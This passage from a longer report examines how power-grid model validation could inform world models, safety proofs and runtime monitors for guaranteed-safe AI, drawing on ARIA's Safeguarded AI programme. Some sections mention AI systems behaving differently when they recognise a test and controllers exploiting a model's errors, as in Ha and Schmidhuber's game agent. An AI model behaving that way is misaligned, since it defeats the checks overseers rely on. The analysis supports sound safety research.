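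Engineers can rely less on such predictions. Taylor and colleagues thought that the margins utilities applied to simulation results were usually too small. Bonneville, for example, used a margin of a few hundred megawatts on the 4,800 MW intertie. After the 1996 outages, Bonneville began developing a control system that measures voltages across the Northwest and can trip generators or switch capacitors if the voltages fall too far. The system can respond to an instability that no study predicted, but its designers still used simulations to tune it because severe disturbances are rare.

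### Confirming a model without proving it

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz described the general problem to earth scientists in a 1994 *Science* article, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They used "verify" to mean establishing that a model is true, which is much more than checking it against documents. They argued that this is possible only for a closed system, in which everything relevant is known. Natural systems are open, because scientists have incomplete measurements of them and need further assumptions to turn those measurements into model inputs.

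A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is correct, because another model might have made the same prediction, or two errors in the same model might have cancelled out. A failed prediction shows that some assumption is wrong, but not which one. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can confirm a model, meaning add support for it, but only ever partially. They thought models were most useful for challenging existing ideas and exploring "what if" questions.

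Much of this applies to the grid. Bonneville and Powertech both matched the August 1996 oscillations, though they made different assumptions about load, and there may have been offsetting errors behind the interim model's 20 percent. People built the grid, so engineers know far more about it than geologists know about an aquifer. But the grid is still an open system, because customers, weather and software updates keep changing it.

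Grid engineers have a practical answer to Oreskes, though they did not write it as a reply. Many parts of their models rest on physics that does not change between disturbances. A rotor follows the same equation of motion in a mild swing and a severe one, and its inertia can be measured separately. Kosterev similarly argued that generator models can be very accurate because they represent well-defined equipment under the industry's control, whereas load models can be tuned to explain past events but can predict future ones "only in principle, and not in detail".

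Repeated tests add more support if they differ from one another. The need for motors in load models has this kind of support. A 1983 blackout in Sweden happened on a different grid, 13 years before the western outages, and simulations of it also failed until engineers added induction motors.

This answer justifies some extrapolation, but not to mechanisms that the model lacks or that no test has exercised. Before relying on a model for a new contingency, a planner can list the mechanisms likely to matter, such as governor response, exciter limits and motor stalling, and look for a measurement that tested each one. For the interim load model, a planner would have found good evidence on slow oscillations and none on stalled air conditioners.

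## What a safety proof needs from a world model

Before July 2004, an engineer could have used the western load model to write a valid proof that voltage near Los Angeles would recover immediately after a fault. The conclusion would have been wrong because the model contained no air conditioners that could stall. Guaranteed-safe AI also depends on proofs about models, so it needs some protection against such omissions. It mainly does this by using models that allow a range of behaviours wide enough to include the real one.

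### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI by three components: a world model of the AI system's surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects on those surroundings are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier may bound the probability that the system meets the specification instead of proving outright that it does.

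For an AI system that decides how much power each plant on a grid produces, the world model would include the grid's lines, plants and loads. The specification might require that the chance of cutting off customers in the next hour stays below one in a million. The verifier would calculate whether the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from past observations, keeps the chance below that limit in the modelled grid.

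The verifier has to do more than run tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, which suggests that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But people may later drive more aggressively around such cars, which would invalidate the estimate. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and want at least Level 8, which can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. A Level 9 verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

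Under the definition, the world model should also include all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, conservatively over-approximate them. An over-approximate model allows more behaviour than the real world can produce. This makes it cautious, and reduces the risk of leaving out possible behaviour, which can make the proof worthless. For the solar plants at Blue Cut, such a model would allow every recovery time that owners reported and the much longer one seen in the real event.

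### How such a model would be built and checked

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | No separate model to check |
| 1 | A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody can read | Mainly by its predictions |
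| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates cause-and-effect models | See whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more cause-and-effect models, perhaps machine-generated | Experts audit them fully |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena | Prove that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No model needed |

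They suggest several ways to build a world model. Engineers can write it by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as they do for aircraft controllers. Language models could write it as a program that people can read, though the program's predictions might not be accurate enough. A learning system could also use data to estimate the probability of each of many theories. Computing these probabilities exactly is usually too hard, but approximations improve with more computation.

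More computation does not supply missing data, however, so it could not have separated the two motor shares in the substation example.

The most ambitious option is to derive the model from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physical laws would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells. A grid model similarly needs data on which circuit breakers are open. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to combine stronger models of engineered equipment with weaker models of people.

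They rate handwritten models at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high for a grid model, because its load data are based on surveys and engineering judgment. Level 3 looks like a better fit. Expert audits and proofs resemble what the grid industry calls verification, so somebody would still have to validate the model against measurements.

### One trajectory or a set of them

A best-fit model predicts one trajectory, such as a single curve of voltage against time. Engineers choose its parameters to keep the error small, so the real curve may lie on either side of it. A set-valued model predicts all the values that its uncertain inputs and parameters allow at each moment, which engineers call its reachable set. The model is "reachset-conformant" if

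Y_k(model) ⊇ Y_k(real system) for every time step k

where Y_k is the set of outputs possible at step k in a given situation. If the model's set never touches the unsafe region, the real system cannot enter it either.

In the two-line example, after one line fails, the other can carry 3,000 MW at normal voltage. A best-fit model might predict that the voltage at both ends sags to 96 percent of normal, giving a maximum of 2,765 MW. A set-valued model might allow anything from 92 to 100 percent, so a proof has to hold at 92 percent, where the maximum is 2,539 MW. If the voltage really sags to 90 percent, the line can carry only 2,430 MW, and the grid would still fail if an operator sent 2,500 MW with a valid proof. Extending the range down to 88 percent would cover this case but lower the proven limit to 2,323 MW.

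A failed proof is also hard to interpret. *Power System CBFs* (2026), which applies the method to power systems, describes its safety certificate as sound but one-sided. The modelled system is safe if the calculated set does not overlap the unsafe region, but an overlap does not prove it unsafe, because the overlap may consist entirely of behaviour the system could never produce.

Whether a proof about the model also holds for the grid depends partly on the specification. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks reachset conformance as the weakest of three such relations, because it compares outputs one time step at a time. A model might allow voltages between 85 and 100 percent at every instant, while each of its voltage curves rises above 90 percent at least once a second. A real voltage that stays at 87 percent for ten seconds would be within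 the allowed range throughout. Yet a proof that the voltage never stays below 90 percent for two seconds would be correct for the model and false for the grid. To rule out slow voltage recovery, engineers would need a stronger relation that compares whole trajectories, or a specification that they can check one instant at a time.

### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

Engineers can sometimes attach a probability to what they don't know. Years of weather records, for example, show how often a wind forecast is wrong by a given amount. When nobody can attach a reliable probability, the uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. For instance, an engineer may know that an undocumented trip setting lies between 1.10 and 1.20 times normal voltage but have no basis for saying which values are more likely.

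Treating the second kind like the first can hide a serious risk. Suppose 100 solar plants of 30 MW each have unknown trip settings in that range, and a fault raises the voltage to 1.12. An engineer who assumes that every value is equally likely and that the plants' settings are independent will give each plant a 20 percent chance of tripping. That implies an expected loss of 600 MW and almost no chance of losing more than 1,200 MW. But if all the plants use the same manufacturer's default, there is a 20 percent chance of losing all 3,000 MW at once.

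A world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues formally define it, can represent both kinds of uncertainty. For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution describes chance, and the set covers uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. They suggest treating human behaviour the same way. The model would list the ways people might behave, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe under each one. For the solar plants, the verifier would have to allow for the full 3,000 MW. That is safe but expensive, and with enough uncertainty of this kind, the verifier might reject every useful action.

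### Adding the two risks

A safety proof relative to a set of models leaves two ways for harm to occur. It can happen even though one of the models is right, or because none of them is. If harm has probability at most e under every model in the set, and reality lies outside the set with probability at most d, then over the same period

total risk ≤ e + d

The first term covers harm that happens while reality is inside the set. The second covers every case where reality is outside it, under the worst-case assumption that harm always follows.

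| e, from the proof | d, from evidence about the model | Upper limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 10.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger (first row to second) lowers the total only from 1.1 percent to about 1 percent. Cutting d to 1 in 1,000 with better evidence about the model lowers the total to 0.2 percent, even with the weaker proof.

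The proof gives e, but d must be established separately. Five successful comparisons with new disturbances cannot rule out a 45 percent chance of failure on the next one. To support a d of 1 in 20,000 by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 60,000 independent tests without a failure. They can use knowledge of the equipment to argue for a smaller d, but the total is then only as reliable as that argument. Without a number for d, the inequality gives no useful limit, however small e is.

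Engineers can lower d by widening the set of models, but harm may be more likely in the added models, so e usually rises or the proof fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 99.8 percent over a day but only about 42 percent over a year of 8,760 hours. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but 365 daily approvals carry the same yearly risk as one year-long approval unless the daily checks catch errors in the model.

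### Widening a model until it contains the recordings

Conformance checking is a way to build a set-valued model from measurements. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe it and try it on a car brake:

1. Fit an ordinary model that predicts one trajectory.
2. Add uncertain terms to its equations, each free to vary within a certain width.
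3. Find the widths that give the smallest reachable sets while still containing every recorded trajectory.
4. Test the widened model on recordings that played no part in the fit.

Step 3 keeps the sets small because a model that allowed everything would contain every recording but could prove nothing. The method also gives a statistical guarantee. If engineers choose p parameters from n recorded tests, then on average the chance that a new test stays inside the sets is at least

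1 − p / (n + 1)

Lützow and colleagues recorded eight brake applications from 100 km/h, at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. They used six of the tests to set six widths, and the resulting sets also contained the pressure and torque measured in the other two. Those two were fairly easy cases, because the brake stayed dry and the first six tests had covered each of their conditions separately.

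With six widths and six tests, the formula guarantees only 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. A 95 percent guarantee would take 119 tests, and a 99 percent guarantee would take 599. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests over a wider range of conditions.

The formula also requires the new test to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. All eight tests used the same braking pressure, so the guarantee doesn't cover harder braking. Friction was a main source of uncertainty, but the calculation gave zero width to both friction terms and put a fixed allowance on torque instead. That allowance was enough at the recorded pressure but may be too small at higher pressures. In the model's equations, doubling the pressure doubles the torque error caused by a given friction error, while the allowance stays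 the same.

The researchers then changed the control software, doubling the gain of the pressure controller, and recorded one more test. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed, which took the brake outside its sets. They widened two of the terms, from 1.30 to 1.71 and from 0.27 to 0.73, and the new sets contained the recording. But they had used that recording to choose the widths, so nobody had yet tested the updated model on the changed brake.

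Engineers can calibrate the parts of a system separately, which helps when the system is as large as a grid. Lützow and colleagues prove that if each part's model contains that part's behaviour, and the model of the connections covers the real ones, then the combined model contains the behaviour of the whole. Ordinary models lack this property, as WECC's engineers found when plant models that looked accurate became unstable together. Combining separately calibrated parts can make the model more conservative, as with the brake model, which had wider sets when assembled from parts than when fitted as a whole. The proof for feedback loops also assumes a delay of at least one time step. In a grid simulation, plants and the network usually affect one another's voltage and current within the same step, so engineers would first have to show that the result applies.

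### The water level in a Munich power plant

*Formal Analysis of Drum-Boiler Units to Maximize the Load-Following Capabilities* (El-Guindy, Han and Althoff) applies a similar method to a 450 MW gas and steam plant in Munich. The plant's boiler has a drum in which steam separates from water. If the water rises more than 300 mm above its normal level, it can carry over into the next stage, and if it falls more than 300 mm below, tubes can overheat and rupture. The boiler had shut down several times because the level left this range. A new controller performed better, but the operators doubted its safety because it relied on a mathematical model.

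The researchers compared the model's output with plant measurements and took the largest error in any of n experiments as the half-width of an error set:

E = [−γ, γ], where γ is the largest gap between simulation and measurement

They stopped adding experiments when doubling the number enlarged the set by only a tiny fraction, such as 0.1 percent, and suggested adding a safety factor. They then calculated every water level that the model could reach with errors of this size. For load changes equivalent to 40 MW, the level always stayed within the limits. The method was meant to be fast enough for an operator to check a requested change before accepting it.

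El-Guindy and colleagues describe this result as a formal guarantee, but they call the step from plant to model "systematic but not formal", because there is no formal way to turn reality into mathematics. The stopping rule can be met without testing every condition. If the first 100 experiments all have a working feedwater valve, another 100 like them will probably not enlarge the error set, but the model's error when the valve sticks will still be unknown. The researchers wanted measurements from the plant's entire operating range, which helps, but they could include only conditions that somebody had recorded.

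*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that, in general, engineers can check conformance for the samples they have but cannot prove it for all others. For example, widening the range of motor percentages in the western load model would not have brought the slow recovery of July 2004 inside the model's reachable set.

### Watching the model while the system runs

Since nobody can be sure that the set is wide enough, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI system while it operates. The monitor compares observations with the world model and disables the main controller if they don't match. Just switching the system off may be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car on a motorway, so a trustworthy backup controller has to bring it to a safe state. In their car example, the backup has weaker guarantees than the main controller, but they rely on fewer assumptions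 about the road.

This works only if

time to detect the mismatch + time to reach a safe state < time until harm

In August 1996, a damping monitor might have given western operators about six minutes of warning. Spain's first large losses in 2025 came within 20 seconds, which is too short for people to respond but possibly long enough for an automatic controller. The inverters at Blue Cut tripped within 10 milliseconds. A recorder that takes 60 samples a second has 17 milliseconds between samples, so the plants could have tripped between one sample and the next.

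Some errors, such as a wrong trip setting, give no warning. In Virginia in July 2024, a monitor whose model lacked the data centres' dip counters would have detected the error only after the third dip, when most of the load had already disconnected. A backup controller could still have limited what followed if its own model covered a loss of that size.

A planner can prepare for such cases by keeping enough margin for the grid to survive the sudden loss before any fallback begins. The N-1 criterion already requires this for single failures. But the planner has to know roughly how large the loss could be, and that estimate again depends on the model.

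### ARIA's programme and its grid work

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which has run since mid-2024 and is developing tools for proofs of this kind. ARIA originally described a programme that would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. One part would develop tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would use machine learning to help experts build the models, and a third would apply the results.

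Power grids were among the early applications. Balancing supply and demand is an attractive use because it is expensive. Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on it, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* describes a project, dated February 2025 to May 2026, on coordinating millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Controlling so many devices centrally is impractical, and the researchers argue that grid operators have not adopted AI alternatives because they lack safety guarantees.

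The programme changed direction in late 2025. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities that the programme's machine-learning part was meant to develop, so ARIA cancelled that part. The tools would now cover software, hardware and other subjects as well as the control of physical systems. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for internet connections, including those used by power grids. A firewall's world model mainly has to describe what an attacker can send and do, and it can leave out details of grid behaviour such as how air conditioners respond on a hot day.

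Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, confirms this change. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient. Its applications start with cybersecurity. Ammann still expects large benefits in grid balancing, among other domains, and the thesis lists grid modelling and transmission planning among possible applications.

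The thesis keeps the main ideas of the 2024 framework. Ammann wants models that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and monitors that check whether observations fit the model. For physical systems, she describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. She also expects human review to focus on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proof work.

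The grid project has published more on control than on validating models. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists among its main outputs GradMAP, a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a study of how AI data centres could help steady grid frequency. The project's three objectives were to develop a set of test problems, build a software platform for training and comparing AI controllers, and extend that platform to ARIA's gatekeeper approach. None of them includes comparing a grid model with recordings of a real disturbance. Even if a controller passed every test on such a platform, a grid operator would still need separate evidence that the simulated network behaves like the real one.

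## Whether grid validation can serve as a template for AI world models

The grid industry has routines for checking whether a simulated network behaves like the real one. Developers could copy them for an AI system that runs part of a grid, and perhaps for other AI systems. How much they could copy depends mainly on what the system is allowed to do and how well people can measure its surroundings.

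### The case for copying the grid

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI have themselves chosen grids as an application. The original thesis for ARIA's programme listed balancing electricity grids first among possible early demonstrations. In AI Frontiers, Dalrymple argued that tests cover only a tiny fraction of what a grid controller may face. Engineers might test the controller for equipment failures in many kinds of weather but never for a transformer that overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. He wanted the controller to come with a proof that quantities such as voltage and backup power would stay within set limits. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller. He added that the guarantee holds only where the real setting is consistent with the mathematical model.

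Grid engineers have more experience than most in testing that condition, and their field makes it easier to test. The physics of rotors is well known, and a specification such as a minimum voltage refers to something a meter can measure. Engineers can use fast recordings of each new disturbance to test and correct their models, and every plant model has a named owner who is responsible for its faults. The cut in the California-Oregon Intertie's limit after 1996 also gave the companies using the line a financial reason to get the model fixed.

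Explicit models also let outsiders object. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, two of the framework's co-authors, Ammann said that a guarantee based on a world model always rests on assumptions, but people can at least see and criticise them. In the dispute over the August 1996 outage, for example, Bonneville's engineers could attack Powertech's assumption about load because it was written down. They could not have done so if the model had been a neural network trained to produce the same curves.

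Dalrymple and colleagues draw encouragement from bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better structural theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

### The case against

Meeting a grid tolerance shows that a simulation came close to a past recording, but a safety proof requires a limit on the model's future errors, including for actions nobody has tried. A model that meets NERC's example tolerance by simulating a flow within 10 percent of the measured one could still be off by more than 10 percent next time.

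Much of the industry's knowledge also came from failures, such as the 1996 outages and the slow voltage recovery of 2004. Fixing one error sometimes led to another, as when the composite load model predicted too much stalling. Dalrymple criticises AI testing because developers patch one failure at a time and each patch may cause another. If that criticism is right, it applies to grid validation too.

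Grid models have repeatedly omitted equipment behaviour that mattered, and the omission was different each time. In 2016 solar inverters tripped because they miscalculated frequency, in 2021 others tripped on a shift in voltage angle, and in 2024 data centres disconnected because their controls counted voltage dips. Fixing the first omission would not have revealed the second or third. The grid survived all three events because it had enough reserve to cover the loss, so its survival does not show that the models were good.

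The grid is an unusually favourable case. Engineers have good equations for generators and lines, and their worst errors have often come from customers' equipment and software settings. Many proposed uses of AI consist mostly of parts that are similarly hard to model. In biology, simulations are still far from covering a whole person. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of about 2 billion atoms, while a person has trillions of more complex cells that interact for decades.

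### Critics of formal guarantees, and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, made the central objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He said the framework does not solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world and that the verifier is sound. He would rather have researchers list possible threats and examine each directly. He also thought that even a neural network with a few billion parameters was far too large for current verification tools, but he still wanted formal verification to be part of a wider portfolio of approaches.

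The western load model's failure in 2004 supports his main point. But moving the problem can still help if the new version is easier to check, as an explicit model is, because engineers can compare it with recordings. Listing threats has the same weakness as modelling, since planners who had never heard of a data centre's dip counter would have left it off the list too.

Ammann concedes in her thesis that a neural network may be too large for a direct proof that it keeps a power grid stable, but she proposes training an AI system to find a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, which works somewhat like a measure of energy. If the function's value falls along every path that the modelled grid can take, the grid settles down. Finding the function may be very hard, but checking it is much easier. This could make a proof feasible, though it would cover only the model of the grid.

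Other critics stress that mathematics applies to symbols, not to physical systems. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, and showed that its design contained no errors for any permitted input. The proof did not cover defective transistors or the landing itself. These critics also say the framework needs measured starting conditions, which its defenders concede.

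Another criticism is that a regulator or customer who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system in use, but cannot easily tell whether it does. Texas RE's mismatches between reported and actual inverter settings are a simple example of this problem, which Ammann's thesis lists as open.

Defenders reply that nobody has to verify every possible system, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. There is good evidence for this in software. Ammann cites a US defence research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

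They also reply that physicists know the laws governing everyday matter. This helps less than it seems to, because a model can still leave out important parts of the system. Engineers understood induction motors long before 2004, but the western model failed because it left out the motors that stalled.

The best reply is to ask for a narrower guarantee. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds ridiculed the proposal, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A narrower rule would require the machine to prove only that it makes nothing without a digital signature from an approved authority. The authority would still have to judge what is dangerous, but the proof would be about cryptography and hardware. Ride-through rules simplify a grid planner's problem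 in a similar way.

### Six grid practices applied to AI

The published framework includes expert audits, time-limited approvals, and monitoring with a backup controller. The rest of the comparison below is inferred from the grid's record, as the last column shows.

| Grid practice | Counterpart for an AI world model | Does it transfer? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged test | Disturb the surroundings slightly and compare the response with the prediction | With changes | Inference |
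| Settings audit | Check the model's assumptions against the equipment and software in use | Yes, for engineered parts | Partly published |
| Event replay | Feed recorded conditions and actions into the model and compare outcomes | With changes | Inference |
| Acceptance threshold | Require the predicted range to contain the real outcome for every permitted action | Fails in its present form | Partly published |
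| Periodic renewal | Approve the system for a limited time, and check again after changes | With changes | Partly published |
| Derating after a mismatch | Restrict the system's actions until somebody repairs the model | Yes, if the actions have a measurable size | Inference |

In a simple staged test of a battery controller's world model, an engineer could change the batteries' output by a few megawatts and compare the voltage with the prediction. Like a generator test, this would not check the limits and trip settings. People and other AI systems are a different problem, because they may notice a test and respond to it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system might behave differently if it recognises a test environment. A world model that includes such systems could therefore match every test and still be wrong in ordinary use.

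A settings audit requires a model whose parts correspond to things in the world. An auditor can compare a trip threshold of 1.10 in the model with the value set in the relay. A learned simulator may store the same threshold across thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually, so the auditor would have no single value to compare with the relay's.

Event replay works for a power plant because the plant affects the grid mainly through a few electrical quantities at one connection point, where a recorder can capture them. A robot in a home or an AI system that writes to thousands of people has no single point where its effects can be recorded. Replay also tests a model only against events that happened. The Cognitive Revolution's guests want a world model to predict what would follow from action A and from action B, but a recording shows the result of only one of them. For example, if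 a controller has never discharged all its batteries at once, replay can't test a model's prediction of what would happen if it did.

The acceptance threshold needs the biggest change. Working back from a transfer limit to an acceptable error is still useful, but average measures such as NRMSE are not, because the average can be small even when the error at the worst moment is large. The error limit also has to hold for every action the controller might choose, including actions that aren't in the recordings.

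Ten years between checks would be far too long for most AI systems. MOD-026-2's requirement to update a model after a significant change is a better template. For AI, a new controller should count as a change even if its surroundings stay the same, since it may take actions its predecessor never tried and so rely on untested parts of the model. Ammann expects powerful AI systems to push the world into unforeseen conditions, which would make old recordings less relevant.

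Derating would transfer well to a battery fleet. If the controller normally commands up to 300 MW and its world model fails a comparison, the operator can limit it to 200 MW until somebody corrects the model. This goes further than switching to a backup controller during an incident, because the restriction stays in place and costs the owner money. A system that gives medical or political advice has no measure of output equivalent to megawatts. Its operator could cut the number of users, but one harmful answer might still spread widely. Derating also always comes after a mismatch, so it does little to help if the first mismatch is catastrophic.

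### A controller that searches for the model's errors

An AI controller may compare thousands of actions in its world model and choose the one with the best simulated result. This makes it likely to choose an action whose result the model overestimates, a problem that ordinary validation does not test for.

Suppose a controller can choose among 1,000 actions, and each would really leave the grid's slowest oscillation with a damping ratio of 3 percent. That is below the 4 percent danger threshold for the West. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ of 2 percentage points. The controller picks the action with the highest simulated damping, which on average is

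3 + σc

where c is the average value of the largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, about 3.24. The chosen action therefore appears to have a damping ratio of about 9.5 percent, an overstatement of 6.5 points. If an engineer tested the model on actions picked at random, the average error would be close to zero.

| Number of actions compared | Average overstatement for the chosen one |
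|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 points |

More computing power makes the problem worse if the model stays the same. The effect is smaller when some actions really are better than others. If the real damping ratios also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the action that scores best appears 9.2 points better than average, and half of that is real and half is error. Similar actions also tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent chances. But real errors aren't always normally distributed. If a model lacks an overvoltage trip at 1.10 per unit, a controller may choose to run at 1.12 because it looks cheap and safe in the model. The real plant would trip, so the error would be its whole output.

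*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The paper recommended moving each estimate towards what the decision-maker expected beforehand. In the second example above, this would remove half of the winner's apparent advantage, which is the right correction on average.

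In model-based reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error inside a model. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a controller to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of a video game. In one version, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps out of a maximum of 2,100 in the model, but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 for a player making random moves. The controller had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing.

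When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random, its flaws became harder for the controller to exploit. With a suitable amount of randomness, the controller survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. With more randomness, its score in the real game fell to 753. An overcautious grid model has a similar drawback.

Researchers have proposed other defences. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start each simulation from a recorded situation and run it for only a few steps, so that errors have less time to build up. This is harder for a controller that has to avoid an oscillation lasting a minute. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward r for an action by an amount that depends on the model's estimated uncertainty u:

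adjusted reward = r − λu

A larger λ makes the controller more cautious. The method relies on u being high where the model is wrong. But several models trained on the same data may all omit the same trip, in which case their predictions would agree and the penalty would be too small.

A second model can also check the chosen action. Its estimate is right on average if its errors are independent of the first model's, but it still overstates the damping by about 3.2 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Planning and operating models often share data, so a grid operator could not assume that their errors are independent.

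Proofs address only part of this problem. In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Those are only the cases in the model, though. If the model's range of outcomes for each action contains the true outcome, the search does no harm. But suppose each range has only a 99 percent chance of containing the true outcome, and the errors are independent. The true outcomes of about 10 of the 1,000 actions then fall outside their ranges, and the controller is likely to prefer those whose damping the model overstates. For all 1,000 ranges to contain the true outcomes at once with 99 percent probability, the allowance for overstated damping has to grow from about 4.7 to 8.5 points.

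The comparison with bridges is weaker for the same reason. Design rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but a designer looking for a weakness in the rules could probably follow them and still produce a bridge that collapses. Some defenders of formal methods accept this and want proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversary. Such proofs again require a model of what the adversary can do.

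### A grid controller and a general AI system

Grid practice offers most to a controller with a narrow job, such as managing a 500 MW battery fleet. Its operator can measure the relevant quantities, restrict its commands and keep a simple backup controller ready. The operator can also limit the damage from a model error. A jump from full charging to full discharging would change the fleet's output by 1,000 MW, so planners can make sure the grid could survive a sudden change of that size. They would also need to limit the speed of repeated changes, because a fleet that swung back and forth every four seconds could drive the slow oscillation that broke up the western grid.

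These protections do not require the AI system's world model to be right in detail, but they do depend on the grid model that planners use to decide what the grid can survive. The battery operator would therefore still need the tests described above. A certificate could reasonably cover stated conditions for a limited time.

A general AI system acting among people poses a different problem from a power grid, as the framework's advocates mostly acknowledge. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that the framework is not suited to producing a verifiably safe chatbot. She was more interested in uses such as power grids and nuclear plants. Goldhaber said "not yet" about chatbots and hoped to start with infrastructure and software, then extend the models to other areas as AI tools make modelling easier.

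That expansion would need better tools, and each new area would also need measurements, someone responsible for each part of the model, and a specification that people accept. Even a self-driving car sometimes has to cross a double yellow line to avoid a pedestrian, and Goldhaber acknowledged that it is hard to write rules flexible enough to allow this. Widening the model to cover everything developers don't understand would not solve the problem. In Ammann's example, a toxicity model that is always uncertain would reject every chemical.

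Tegmark goes further than either of them, arguing in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are. But regulators get their figures for drugs largely from trials on people rather than from proofs about a model of the body. His example of a successful proof showed that a small program, extracted from a neural network, adds any two numbers correctly, which required no model of the program's surroundings.

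A narrow system can also become more general after it is certified. Hatfield-Dodds argued that a trivial loop of code can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that carries them out. A certificate for software that advises grid operators would therefore not cover the same software once somebody connects it directly to the batteries.

Grid projects have not yet fully tested the template. The programme that Ammann directs dropped a planned second funding call for systems that control physical equipment, though existing projects could run to their scheduled end. Verified cybersecurity software may show that AI can produce useful proofs at scale, but it would be little evidence that anyone can validate a world model that includes customers, weather and undocumented trip settings.
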